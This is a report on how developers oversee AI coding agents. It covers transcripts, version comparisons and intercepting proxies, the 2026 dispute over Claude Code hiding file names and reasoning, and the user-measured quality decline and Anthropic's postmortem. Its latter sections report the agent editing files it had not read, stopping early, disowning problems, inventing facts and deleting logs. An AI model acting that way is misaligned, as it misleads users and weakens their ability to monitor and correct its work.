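# How developer communities oversee AI coding agents

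## What users can see and check in an AI coding agent

An AI coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and SpaceXAI's Grok Build are well-known examples. A developer installs the agent on a computer, opens it in a project's folder and gives it a task in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run from the command line.

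Makers often update AI coding agents and control the servers behind them, so an agent may behave differently from one day to the next, sometimes without any announcement. Much of what the public knows about these changes comes from users and outside developers who have no mandate, no contract with the maker and no right of access to its systems. Their scrutiny is informal oversight, unlike a formal audit, in which an appointed assessor with agreed access applies a stated standard or answers a stated question.

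### One request, from prompt to file edit

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, follows a small task through Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The client, the part of the agent that runs on the user's machine, puts other text before this request: the tools the model may call, general instructions on how to behave, the folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the current folder. The client sends all this to OpenAI's server, which adds its own message. Developers use the term "system prompt" for the maker's instructions that precede the user's words. In Codex, part of the system prompt is in the client and part exists only on the server.

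In Bolin's example, the model's first reply is a request to print the README file. The client runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds. In this example, after more rounds, the client makes the model's edit on disk, and the model ends its turn with a short message about the new diagram.

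Each Codex request normally repeats the whole conversation so far, so a request captured late in the conversation contains most of the history. But the model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI can open. When a conversation grows too long, Codex also replaces it with a shorter version that contains encrypted material.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI have much the same design. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) divides the three products it studied into six parts: the interface, prompt assembly, communication with the model, tool-call handling, command execution and session memory. It then sorts 3,864 publicly reported bugs by the part in which they arose. Tool-call handling accounted for 37.6% and command execution for 25%, so most of the bugs arose close to the user's own machine, where users have some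 chance of inspecting them.

### Where the maker can change the product

A maker can alter an agent at six points, which differ a good deal in what a user would notice.

| Part | How the maker changes it | What a user can observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | On the servers | A new name in the menu, or only a difference in the work |
| System prompt | In a new client version or on the servers | The client's share of the text; nothing of the server's share |
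| Defaults | In a new version or through a flag | Release notes, settings, changed behaviour |
| Permissions | In a new version or through a flag | More or fewer questions before the agent acts |
| Telemetry (data sent to the maker beyond what the model needs) | In a new version or through a flag | Network traffic |
| Server-side flags | On the servers | Changed behaviour under the same version number |

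A large change to an agent's permissions can look small to users. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Version 2.1.283 made auto the default starting mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, whereas earlier versions started in auto only on certain plans. After the update, users see fewer interruptions.

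Anthropic documents that change and records many others in release notes, but there are a lot of notes. Anthropic (2026) published release notes for Claude Code on seven days between October 30 and November 10. The November 9 entry lists more than two dozen items under "Changed". One concerns good default typefaces. Another removes permission prompts for tool calls by mods, a kind of add-on, even where the user's rules require a prompt. Rules that forbid an action still apply.

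Server-side flags are harder to follow because they change what an installed client does without an update. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that Claude Code fetches flags while it runs and turns some features on accordingly. After an upgrade, a feature can be missing in the first session and present in the next. Turning off telemetry also stops the fetch, so the user loses features that depend on it, such as remote control of a session. In November 2026 Anthropic added a setting that stops the flags but leaves telemetry running. Until a fix on April 14, recorded in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the prompt cache, which stores work so the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier conversation, lasted five minutes instead of an hour for subscribers who had turned off telemetry.

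Telemetry is on by default for customers who connect to Anthropic directly. Anthropic's *Data usage* page listed an outside service, Statsig, as the recipient of the usage data in August 2025, and Anthropic itself in 2026. In both versions, Anthropic assures users that the logs contain no code or file paths, which users can either trust or check by inspecting the traffic.

### Four ways of checking

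Saved transcripts are the easiest place to start. Claude Code writes every message, tool call and result to plain-text files on the user's disk and keeps them for 30 days by default. These files are good evidence of what the agent did, and a user can count, for example, how often it read a file before editing it. They are poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Zechner (2025) pointed out in *cchistory* that they omit the system prompt, the tool definitions and the client's side requests to a smaller model, which cover jobs like writing a title for the terminal window or judging whether one command conceals another.

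Comparing successive client versions fills part of that gap. Mario Zechner, a developer and heavy user of Claude Code, had found that when its instructions changed, the way it used its tools tended to change too. Zechner had already written claude-trace, a program that inserts code into the client and copies every request and reply to a file. To build a history, Zechner downloaded each release since 1.0.0 from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, ran it with the prompt "hello" and saved the instructions sent with that prompt.

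Zechner could not copy the prompts straight out of the package because the client assembles them from templates as it runs. An outdated client also checks its version at startup and quits, so Zechner's script searches for the text of the error message and deletes the function that contains it, which lets the old version run. The resulting website, cchistory, updates every 30 minutes and shows the differences between any two versions.

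Zechner found that between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Anthropic had deleted an instruction to explain non-trivial shell commands, whose stated purpose was "to make sure the user understands what you are doing". Anthropic had also cut a request to clean up temporary files and shortened the rules on malicious code. The comparison doesn't show why Anthropic made these changes, and Zechner could only guess that dropping the explanations might reduce server load. It also covers only the client. The model still resisted changing a project's license from MIT to GPL, and Zechner supposed that Anthropic enforced this on its servers.

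Some makers let anyone read their agent's code. OpenAI publishes the Codex client on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, and includes the instructions for each model. rickhigh's newsletter post *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed* lists Grok Build and DeepSeek Harness as other agents with public code. Anthropic obfuscates Claude Code, but for a long time it shipped the package as JavaScript text, which Zechner could reformat, search and edit to remove the function that blocks debugging tools. On April 17, 2026, Anthropic moved to a native binary, a compiled program that generally takes more specialised tools to read. The code, whether published or unpacked, covers everything the client can do, including features that a flag keeps switched off, but it doesn't necessarily show which features run for a given user.

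An intercepting proxy provides the best evidence of what leaves the machine. The user places this program between the client and the internet and sets the computer to trust its certificate, so that the proxy can decrypt each message, record it and pass it on. A capture of this kind exposed Grok Build's upload of whole repositories in July 2026. The method became easier to use with Claude Code in April, the same month that Claude Code's own code became harder to read. On April 10 Anthropic made the client trust the operating system's certificates, so that companies' inspecting proxies would work without extra setup, and on April 16 it added an option to log complete requests and replies for debugging.

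Using a proxy can slightly change the product a user is trying to observe. Claude Code has a setting that sends requests to a different address, which makes them easy to capture, but Anthropic disables remote control and, by default, one form of tool search when that address is not its own. Intercepting requests on their way to Anthropic's usual address should avoid this problem.

None of these methods shows what happens on the maker's servers. If a company replaces the model there or lowers its reasoning effort (how much it thinks before it answers or acts), users can judge only by the quality of the work. A model's output varies from run to run, so one developer's bad week is weak evidence that something changed. The same complaint from many developers is better evidence, but they have to find each other to see that they share it.

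### From a finding to the company

Users usually report faults on an issue tracker, a public list where others can comment or vote. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep one on GitHub. In their study of bugs closed by December 12, 2025, Zhang and colleagues counted 14,804 issues for Claude Code, 7,988 for Gemini CLI and 3,883 for Codex. A single report is easily lost among so many, but votes and confirmations from other users help it stand out. The person who found the fault, or someone who read the report, may also post it to Reddit or to Hacker News, a forum where programmers share and vote on links. If it becomes popular there, journalists may cover it, and by then the company has a reason to respond in the thread, in a statement or with a new release. A finding can skip any of these steps or get no further than one of them.

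Claude Code also has a more private channel, a feedback command that sends the full conversation, including code, to Anthropic. Users can open a public issue as well. If they don't, nobody outside the company can confirm or add to the report.

User reports of ordinary faults do lead to changes in the product. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) traces some of Codex's strategies for managing long conversations and its cache to bugs that users reported. But in such cases, users and the company both want the bug fixed. The outcome is harder to predict when users object to a change the company made on purpose.

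In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what dissatisfied customers can do. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled assuming that voice typically takes time, effort and perhaps money, while exit generally takes none of these, except where loyalty holds people back. Coding agents fit this fairly well. A developer can cancel a subscription in minutes, and Claude Code will even read an instruction file written for a rival agent, which makes switching easier. Capturing and interpreting network traffic to support a complaint takes far longer. But a good issue report lets the company learn which change caused the dissatisfaction, which it can't learn from a cancellation.

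The same essay has a section on when the cost of voice turns into a benefit, and Zechner may be an example. Another developer suggested the project, and Zechner clearly enjoyed it. Zechner already had claude-trace and used an AI model to write the code, so the website took about two hours. If enough capable people find this sort of work interesting, there will be more scrutiny than a comparison of costs would predict, though what they scrutinize will depend on what interests them.

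Research on other kinds of software gives some idea of how individual complaints turn into joint investigations. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses that term for the ways users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" during normal use. It describes four phases, and an audit may stop at any of them: someone notices a problem, that person tells others, the group forms and tests explanations, and in the best case a remedy follows.

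Their fullest example is from September 2020. A Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a darker-skinned colleague, and Twitter's automatic preview showed only the lighter-skinned user. The user swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Others tested their own pictures. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be affecting the result, so a user exchanged the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. The press covered the story. Twitter had tested the system for bias before launch, but it announced that it would rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

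Good evidence does not seem to determine how much attention such an audit gets. In January 2019 a user had shown the same Twitter software cropping out the heads of two women and keeping those of two men, but few people joined in and little came of it, although the users who started the two audits had comparably large followings. Shen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between evidence and attention at two review sites. Guests on Booking.com established that the site would not record an overall score below 2.5 out of 10. They got little publicity, though the company later changed its system. Business owners never proved that Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to advertise, but their claims drew a great deal of attention and led to almost 700 lawsuits, all unsuccessful. These comparisons come from a small and probably skewed sample. The researchers collected 15 cases, starting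 with prominent ones they already knew and finding the rest by searching news and social media, so they were unlikely to include an audit that nobody noticed.

Unlike most of these users, developers who examine coding agents can open the client and read a good part of what it does. Yelp's business owners, for example, had to guess how a filter on a remote server worked. This access should make developers' findings more precise, but it doesn't guarantee that companies will act on them. It is still unclear whether companies explain or undo contested changes because users found them. It is also unclear whom informal oversight represents, since only some users can run a proxy or write a report that others will vote for. A third open question is how it compares with formal audits, whose assessors may see the servers but examine only what their terms allow.

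## Claude Code hides the names of the files it reads (February 2026)

In late January 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's display so that it no longer named each file the agent read. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reproduces the old display, which lists package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md separately, with the number of lines read in each. From version 2.1.20, the display showed only "Read 3 files" for the same work. For searches, it showed "Searched for 1 pattern" instead of the search text. To see the names, users had to press Ctrl+O and open a more detailed transcript. The display still showed file edits and command output.

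In the release notes for 2.1.20, dated January 27, Anthropic wrote only one thing about these summary lines, which is that they now use the present tense while the agent works and the past tense when it finishes. It didn't mention removing the file names. Anthropic had been fixing bugs in a collapsed "Reading X files…" line since January 7, so some form of the new display was already in the client, perhaps switched on only for staff. On January 9 it had made file paths clickable in some terminals, but 2.1.20 removed the paths of the files Claude Code reads from the default screen.

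### The complaints and Anthropic's reply

Users objected on Claude Code's issue tracker, most visibly in issue 21151. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads it at Anthropic, asked them to try the new display for a few days and reported that the company's own developers liked the reduced noise. He then suggested verbose mode, an existing setting that showed file names. But it also showed the model's thinking, the full output of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) and the output of hooks (scripts that users set to run at certain moments). When users said this was far too much, Cherny began removing the other material from verbose mode.

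A blogger using the name Yoshi thought this missed the point and wrote *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*. The post appeared on Hacker News at 6:23 PM on February 11 and had 574 points by the end of the day. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied at 10:14 PM with a long explanation and then answered individual users.

Cherny's main argument was that the models had changed. When Anthropic released Claude Code, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds "before going off the rails". A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Longer runs involve more tool calls, and each call used to add lines to the screen. Cherny wrote that users "don't want to drown in a sea of log output", so the team wanted to show what mattered most and let users see the rest with a keystroke. He said that Anthropic's staff had used the new design for over a month before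 release and that it gave "an experience that most users preferred", but acknowledged that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

Hiding file names makes more sense on longer runs, because somebody who leaves an agent alone for an hour will not be watching them. On February 16, a user called beardyw posted The Register's article on the dispute, *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, to Hacker News. One commenter there said the change makes sense for teams of agents that work without supervision, but thought that even the latest models still went off course too often to be trusted that way.

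One user asked why Claude Code should display "Read 4 files" at all if the line contained nothing useful. Cherny answered that future models might justify hiding more, but "I don't think we're there yet". That is a reason to let users follow the agent's work, but a file count doesn't help them much, because it can show that the agent is busy but not whether it is reading the right files.

Cherny also argued that some terminals are slow to draw large amounts of text. One developer pointed out that terminals have been able to print about a megabyte per second for decades, and others blamed Claude Code's own drawing code, which uses React, a library best known for web pages. Cherny said the team had recently rewritten that code and could now show more. Three short file names are very little text, so slow drawing is a better reason for limiting full transcripts than for removing names.

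### How users had been using the names

Many users had relied on the names to decide whether to interrupt. A chief technology officer working in a large shared codebase explained that files containing the word "payment" or "onboarding" may belong to different parts of the business. At least once a day, after a hurried prompt, the model would start in the wrong part. This user wanted to check the names for about three seconds before moving on to another task, often in a different Claude session. So even someone who left the agent unattended could need the names at the start.

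Other users had similar habits. One interrupted Claude when the list of files showed that it lacked some context, and reported saving thousands of tokens, the units of text that count toward a user's limits or bill. Another pressed Escape when the agent began searching an entire directory tree for a fact the user could have supplied.

The names also matter for security. Bolin's walk through Codex showed that whatever an agent reads becomes part of the conversation that the client sends to the maker's server. A list of files read is therefore a rough list of what has left the machine, and a user who sees an unexpected name, such as a file of passwords, can investigate. The first commenter in the February 16 thread argued more broadly that anyone who lets an AI touch their files will "want to know exactly which files". The comment was partly about unwanted edits, which Claude Code still displayed.

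The most serious objection came from a user who relies on a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on the screen. "Sighted users lost convenience. I lost the ability to trust the tool," the user told Cherny. Claude Code now offered either a count of files without their names or a verbose mode that included thinking and whole transcripts. The user had to listen line by line to output that a sighted person could skip past. Apparently the same person wrote in a later comment that Codex, a rival product, was even harder to follow by ear.

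### A new meaning for verbose mode

In the Hacker News thread, Cherny explained that verbose mode now showed file paths and search patterns, much as the old default had, which most people didn't realize. Anthropic had moved thinking and hook output behind Ctrl+O, and the full output of subagents was to follow in the next day's release.

| Setting | Before version 2.1.20 | From version 2.1.20 | After the change to verbose mode |
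| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Names of files and search patterns | Counts only | Counts only |
| Verbose mode | Names, plus thinking, hook output and subagent output | The same | Names, without full thinking, hook output or subagent output |

This gave the objectors most of what they had asked for, but many of them didn't realise it. They kept replying that they didn't want verbose mode, because they remembered the old one. One complained that it was far too verbose, then admitted not knowing there was a new version. Another user suggested that Anthropic should have retired the name, and Cherny agreed that "in hindsight, we probably should have renamed it". None of the release notes from January 27 to February 18 announces the new meaning of verbose mode.

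Anthropic only partly reversed the change. It kept the new default and made an existing option, verbose mode, work much like the old default. This may have been an improvement for the screen-reader user, since verbose mode was now supposed to provide the file names without the long transcripts, but that user still wanted to know whether the screen reader would read out anything else in that mode.

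People who had liked the old verbose mode lost its display of the model's full thinking. One user in the thread had been reading the thinking alongside the model's actions, because the model often said it needed to look at several things and then didn't. Seeing this as it happened let the user step in. The user asked for one mode with the thinking and another with the thinking and full output. Cherny replied that Anthropic had "more or less" done this, but the new verbose mode showed the file paths without the full thinking.

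Ctrl+O was only a partial substitute. A user who tested it found that it expanded only the last four messages and that expanding the rest required a second shortcut. Cherny promised to raise the limit to between 10 and 20 messages.

Users repeatedly asked for a separate setting that would show only file names. Cherny said the team wanted to avoid "overly-specific settings" and expected verbose mode to hold up better as the product changed. His reasoning has some merit because every setting adds maintenance and testing work, but Anthropic added very specific settings in the same weeks. On January 14 it let users hide the message saying how long a turn took. On January 29, two days after version 2.1.20, it let them choose the playful verbs that Claude Code displays while it works. It's hard to see why file names deserved a setting less than the verbs did.

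### The display after February

Anthropic made another concession, this time in the default display. Version 2.1.45, released on February 17, shows the file or search pattern that Claude Code is currently processing on a line beneath the count. The release note doesn't mention the complaints, but the change came six days after the Hacker News thread and provides part of what the technology officer had asked for. The name disappears when the agent finishes that group of reads, so only someone watching at the time can see it.

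The change affected only the display. Claude Code still saved every file name in the transcripts on the user's disk. Sawers describes claude-devtools, a free program that one developer wrote in response. It reads those transcripts as the agent works and lists the file reads, searches and edits in a separate window, with a breakdown of token use.

Another developer's patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, modifies the client itself. It finds the function that draws the summary line and adds the file names in dim text, so that "Read 3 files" becomes "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". If there are more than three files, it prints the last name and the number of others. The summary normally stays on one line, so the patch addresses the complaint about noise well. According to the patch's documentation, Claude Code already had the names but discarded them when it collapsed the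 line, which made a session's history harder to skim.

In June 2026, the documentation still described the bare count of files as the default. The evidence for the end of the year is weaker, but Anthropic's release notes from October 30 to November 10 don't mention restoring the names, so the default is probably still a count, with the current file visible only while Claude Code is working. On April 8, Anthropic also added an optional focus view that shows even less, reducing each turn to the user's prompt, a one-line summary of the tools used and the final answer.

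### Did most users prefer the change?

The public evidence for Cherny's statement that most users preferred the new display was weak, though the statement may well be true. The evidence was a month of use inside Anthropic and a general remark that the company often heard from users who found the output overwhelming. Anthropic's staff are unusual users because they knew the change was coming and could ask a colleague where the names had gone. Cherny gave no survey results, usage figures or number of testers. Cherny later used a similar argument for hiding the model's reasoning, writing that "most people don't look at it", again without a figure.

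Anthropic may have had better data, since its telemetry could in principle show how many people pressed Ctrl+O or switched on verbose mode after the update. Low numbers would still be hard to interpret, because some people who missed the names didn't know how to get them back. One user in the thread wondered whether the change bothered anyone else, and asked for a temporary message explaining how to see the names.

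The critics had no evidence about the majority either. Issue 21151 had 184 reactions when the author of the patch checked, and the Hacker News thread had 574 points, but both attracted annoyed users, and contented users had little reason to post. Readers may also have voted for the Hacker News thread only because they found the subject interesting. Anthropic had some support in the discussions. A developer who runs at least five agents all day welcomed the shorter output, and another commenter wanted an option to hide all the code. One user who missed the names assumed, without any figures, that they were in the minority.

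The complaints showed that some people used the file names for specific purposes, and that for at least one of them, losing the names was much more than an annoyance. These users would still have reason to want the names even if nine in ten users liked the new screen. The size of the majority matters for choosing a default, but it has little bearing on whether the other users should have a setting to show the names.

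## Claude Code's loss of quality and the users who measured it (March to April 2026)

When Anthropic took file names off Claude Code's screen in February 2026, users could still find them in the transcripts on their disks. Those transcripts also included the model's thinking, a readable account of how it reasoned before it answered or acted. On March 5 Anthropic began to leave the thinking out of new transcripts, so users could not recover it from those files. By March 12 it had disappeared completely from one developer's new transcripts.

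In the same weeks, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. They said it edited files it hadn't read, gave up early and chose quick fixes over correct ones. Some suspected that Anthropic had made the model reason less to save computing power, then hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Anthropic denied degrading the model on purpose, but on April 23 it acknowledged that three of its changes had made Claude Code worse.

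### Issue 42796

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, opened issue 42796 on Claude Code's tracker. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes the complaint that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Many users were making similar complaints, but Laurenzo attached a statistical analysis of 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. The files contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks (separate stretches of reasoning).

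The session data seem to have belonged to another developer, Ben Vanik, although press coverage generally treated them as Laurenzo's and one commentary, *The Claude Code Nerf*, describes her analysing sessions on her own machine. Vanik, writing as benvanik (2026), posted the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explained that Claude had produced it "based on my extensive data". Laurenzo wrote of what "we" had seen, so the two presumably work together. Three of the four projects in the data are parts of IREE, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models.

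The analysis therefore describes one very heavy user, who left agents working alone for half an hour or more on C code and GPU drivers. It could show that Claude Code had changed for work like that, but not how many other users had the same problem.

### Reads, edits and interruptions

The main measure is the ratio of file reads to edits in the transcripts. A careful agent reads the file it is about to change, and usually some related files and tests. In Vanik's figures, the ratio fell from 6.6 reads per edit to 2.0.

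| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Self-corrections are phrases like "oh wait" and "let me reconsider" in the agent's output. From March 24 to April 1 they rose again to 26.6, and interruptions reached 11.4. The interruptions are probably the best evidence of lower quality, because an interruption generally means that the user saw something going wrong, while fewer reads could also mean the agent needed less searching to find the right file.

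The baseline from the early period is small. The 6.2% represents only 72 edits, which implies a total of about 1,200, compared with roughly 15,000 for March 8 to 23. There was no January comparison because, according to Vanik, Claude had deleted most of that month's logs. The ratio was also falling from the start. It was 21.8 in the first, partial week, then 6.3, 5.2 and 2.8, and it stayed between 1.6 and 3.2 from the week of February 16 onward.

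In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE. The results were encouraging, so in early March Vanik expanded to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects. New projects may involve more new code and less reading, and someone watching ten agents may interrupt them more abruptly. This could explain some of the change in March. But the ratio had already dropped to 2.8 in mid-February, before Vanik expanded. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched that month, is a better candidate for the earlier drop. The analysis doesn't break down the data by model, so it can't distinguish a fault in the product from a difference in the new model's behavior.

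Vanik had written a stop hook, a script that runs when Claude is about to end its turn. It searches Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and sends Claude back to work if it finds one. The hook fired 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and never before March 8. This was the most quoted number but also the weakest, because Vanik built the hook in response to those incidents, and the earlier zero may only mean that the hook didn't exist yet. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would have given a proper baseline. The analysis states that Claude never behaved this way earlier, yet one of its tables shows six occasions before March 8 when Vanik had to correct Claude for disowning a problem.

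The hook also treats every mention of an "existing bug" as an excuse, though some of those bugs may have been real. One Hacker News user found that Claude was right when it blamed failures on older bugs.

The analysis contains arithmetic errors that reflect Claude's authorship. It reports 173 firings, but its counts by type add up to 149 and its counts by date add up to 176. It marks 1.7 as the lowest weekly ratio, although a 1.6 appears two lines below. It also reports 1,498 requests to Anthropic's servers in February and 119,341 in March, an 80-fold rise. But it lists 5,608 user prompts for February, and each prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February request count is almost certainly incomplete. These errors don't affect the reads per edit, which come from a straightforward count, but they are a reason to distrust the more elaborate claims about waste and cost.

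Even so, this was much better evidence than most of what was circulating. On April 12, an account called BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6's score on its hallucination test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and took this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first run had used six tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%.

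### Estimating the hidden reasoning

To find out whether Claude was thinking less, Claude had to estimate the length of thinking text that was missing from the transcripts. Each thinking block carries a signature, a string of encoded characters that remains when the readable text is gone. In 7,146 blocks that still had both, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Claude estimated the length of the missing text from the signatures, using a rate of about 2.65 signature characters for each character of thinking.

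The median length of the reasoning, estimated from signature lengths, was about 2,200 characters from January 30 to February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. So the reasoning had shrunk by three quarters before Anthropic finished hiding it, and then stayed about the same. This contradicts the analysis's opening summary, in which the hiding "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. It remains possible that Anthropic first reduced the reasoning and later hid the text to conceal the reduction, but signature lengths can't show why Anthropic hid it.

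The estimate may not accurately measure how much the model thought. The text users used to see was apparently a summary of the model's reasoning, so its length may be a poor guide. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic made a similar objection on April 11, writing that changes to these summaries had affected how some users measured Claude's thinking. Once the text was gone, nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the old relationship between its length and signature length still held.

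Vanik's data also went against a popular theory that Claude thought less when Anthropic's servers were busy. After the change, estimated reasoning was 18% shorter in the evening and at night than during Pacific working hours. The analysis still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, because the highest hourly median was now 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times. But without two early-morning hours, which together had only 63 of the more than 10,000 blocks, the ratio is still 2.6.

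### Cherny's two replies

Boris Cherny replied on the issue in early April and copied his reply to Hacker News as bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for the careful analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He wrote that hiding the thinking was "a UI-only change" and did not affect how the model reasoned or how much. The change saved the time needed to prepare summaries, which users could restore with the `showThinkingSummaries` setting. He suspected that Claude had found no thinking in the transcripts and wrongly concluded that there wasn't any.

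That suspicion doesn't fit the analysis very well, since the signature method was meant to work around the missing text and the count of reads and edits didn't use that text. "UI-only" also understated the change. Vanik had captured the traffic with a proxy and found no thinking text in the server's replies, so users had lost the record as well as the display.

Cherny did acknowledge two changes to the reasoning itself. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made adaptive thinking the default, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn instead of working to a fixed budget. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), it had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. Cherny called this the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and said Anthropic had announced it in a dialog when Claude Code opened. One user replied that they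 had learned of the new default only when the output "nosedived", and that they had lost about a day's work.

The obvious remedy was therefore to raise the effort, but according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo replied that the team had already been running at maximum effort and it hadn't helped.

About five hours after his first reply, Cherny reported findings closer to what users had suspected. He had read the transcripts of five bad sessions whose identifiers a user had sent in. Every request had asked for high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny blamed adaptive thinking for "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns" and suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated. One user found that this made a huge difference,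 but the user who had supplied the sessions tried it and still got poor results.

By then Anthropic had closed the issue. Several users asked why it stayed closed while Cherny was describing a real problem in a Hacker News comment that most customers would never see. One user defended Cherny, saying the new transcripts had arrived after the first reply.

### The three causes Anthropic found

Anthropic published its findings on April 23 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributing the complaints to three changes. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

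The first was the medium default. In high-effort mode, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The tests did detect a loss in this case, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. It added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium, and it reversed the change on April 7. VentureBeat found that that day's release note listed only business plans and customers using Anthropic's models through an API key or a cloud provider. By April 23, the higher default applied to everyone.

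The second cause was a bug in a change meant to save money and time. With each request, the client normally sends the whole conversation, including Claude's earlier reasoning, so Claude can see both what it did and why. After a break of more than an hour, the servers have discarded the cached conversation and have to process it all again, so from March 26 Anthropic shortened the conversation the client sent after such a break. The first request after the break was supposed to keep only the latest block of reasoning, and then the client was supposed to go back to sending the reasoning in full.

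But on every later turn, until the developer quit the session, the client again sent the server an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. On the fifth turn, Claude saw its reasoning from the fourth turn and nothing earlier. On the sixth, it had lost the fourth turn's reasoning too. The edits, commands and results all remained in the conversation, so Claude could still see what it had done, but less and less of why. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, and Claude lost its reasoning about the task it was still doing.

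The bug also used up subscribers' limits faster. The cache saves work only when a request begins with the same text as the previous one, but the bug made each request leave out a block that the previous one had contained. Anthropic believes this caused the reports of limits running out too fast. It was probably not the only cause, because on the same day Anthropic also made session limits run out sooner at peak hours, a change it expected to affect about 7% of users.

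Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug and fixed it on April 10. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. The bug showed up only in sessions left idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, even in the public version. When Anthropic later ran its own review tool on the faulty code, the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

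Some users regularly encountered what Anthropic considered a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison reported in a note on the postmortem (Willison (2026)) that he had 11 idle sessions on his machine, after closing dozens more a few days earlier. He estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The third cause was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so when Anthropic released the model on April 16, it added an instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the inquiry, Anthropic tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Its release notes for April 16 had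 listed dozens of changes, including details as minor as the names of plan files, but had omitted the instruction.

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised to test each prompt change more broadly, introduce risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. It credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with finding the problems.

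### Where the two accounts disagree

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse. Willison called their complaints "grounded in real problems", and Anthropic's postmortem strongly supports that view, though it explains rather little of what Vanik measured.

| Change | In force | In the postmortem? | Overlap with Vanik's data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive thinking by default | From February 9 | No | Nearly all of it |
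| Medium effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Yes | From March 4 |
| Thinking text hidden | From March 5 | No | From March 5 |
| Caching bug | March 26 to April 10 | Yes | The last week |
| Word limits | April 16 to 20 | Yes | None |

Excluding the partial first week, reads per edit fell most steeply in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first of the three causes Anthropic gave. The best-known figures in Laurenzo's issue all end by March 25, the day before the caching bug appeared. Only the medium default came early enough to affect them, and it should have made little difference to a team already running at maximum effort. The caching bug may have contributed to the further rise in self-corrections and interruptions at the end of March.

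Adaptive thinking fits the dates far better. It became the default in the week before the ratio dropped, and Cherny connected it with turns on which Claude hadn't reasoned at all. But it arrived with a new model, so Vanik's data can't separate the effects of the two. The postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking or those turns. Anthropic may have come to attribute the turns to the caching bug, which was active when Cherny read the transcripts, or it may still have been investigating. Anthropic published no explanation of the decline that Vanik had measured in February.

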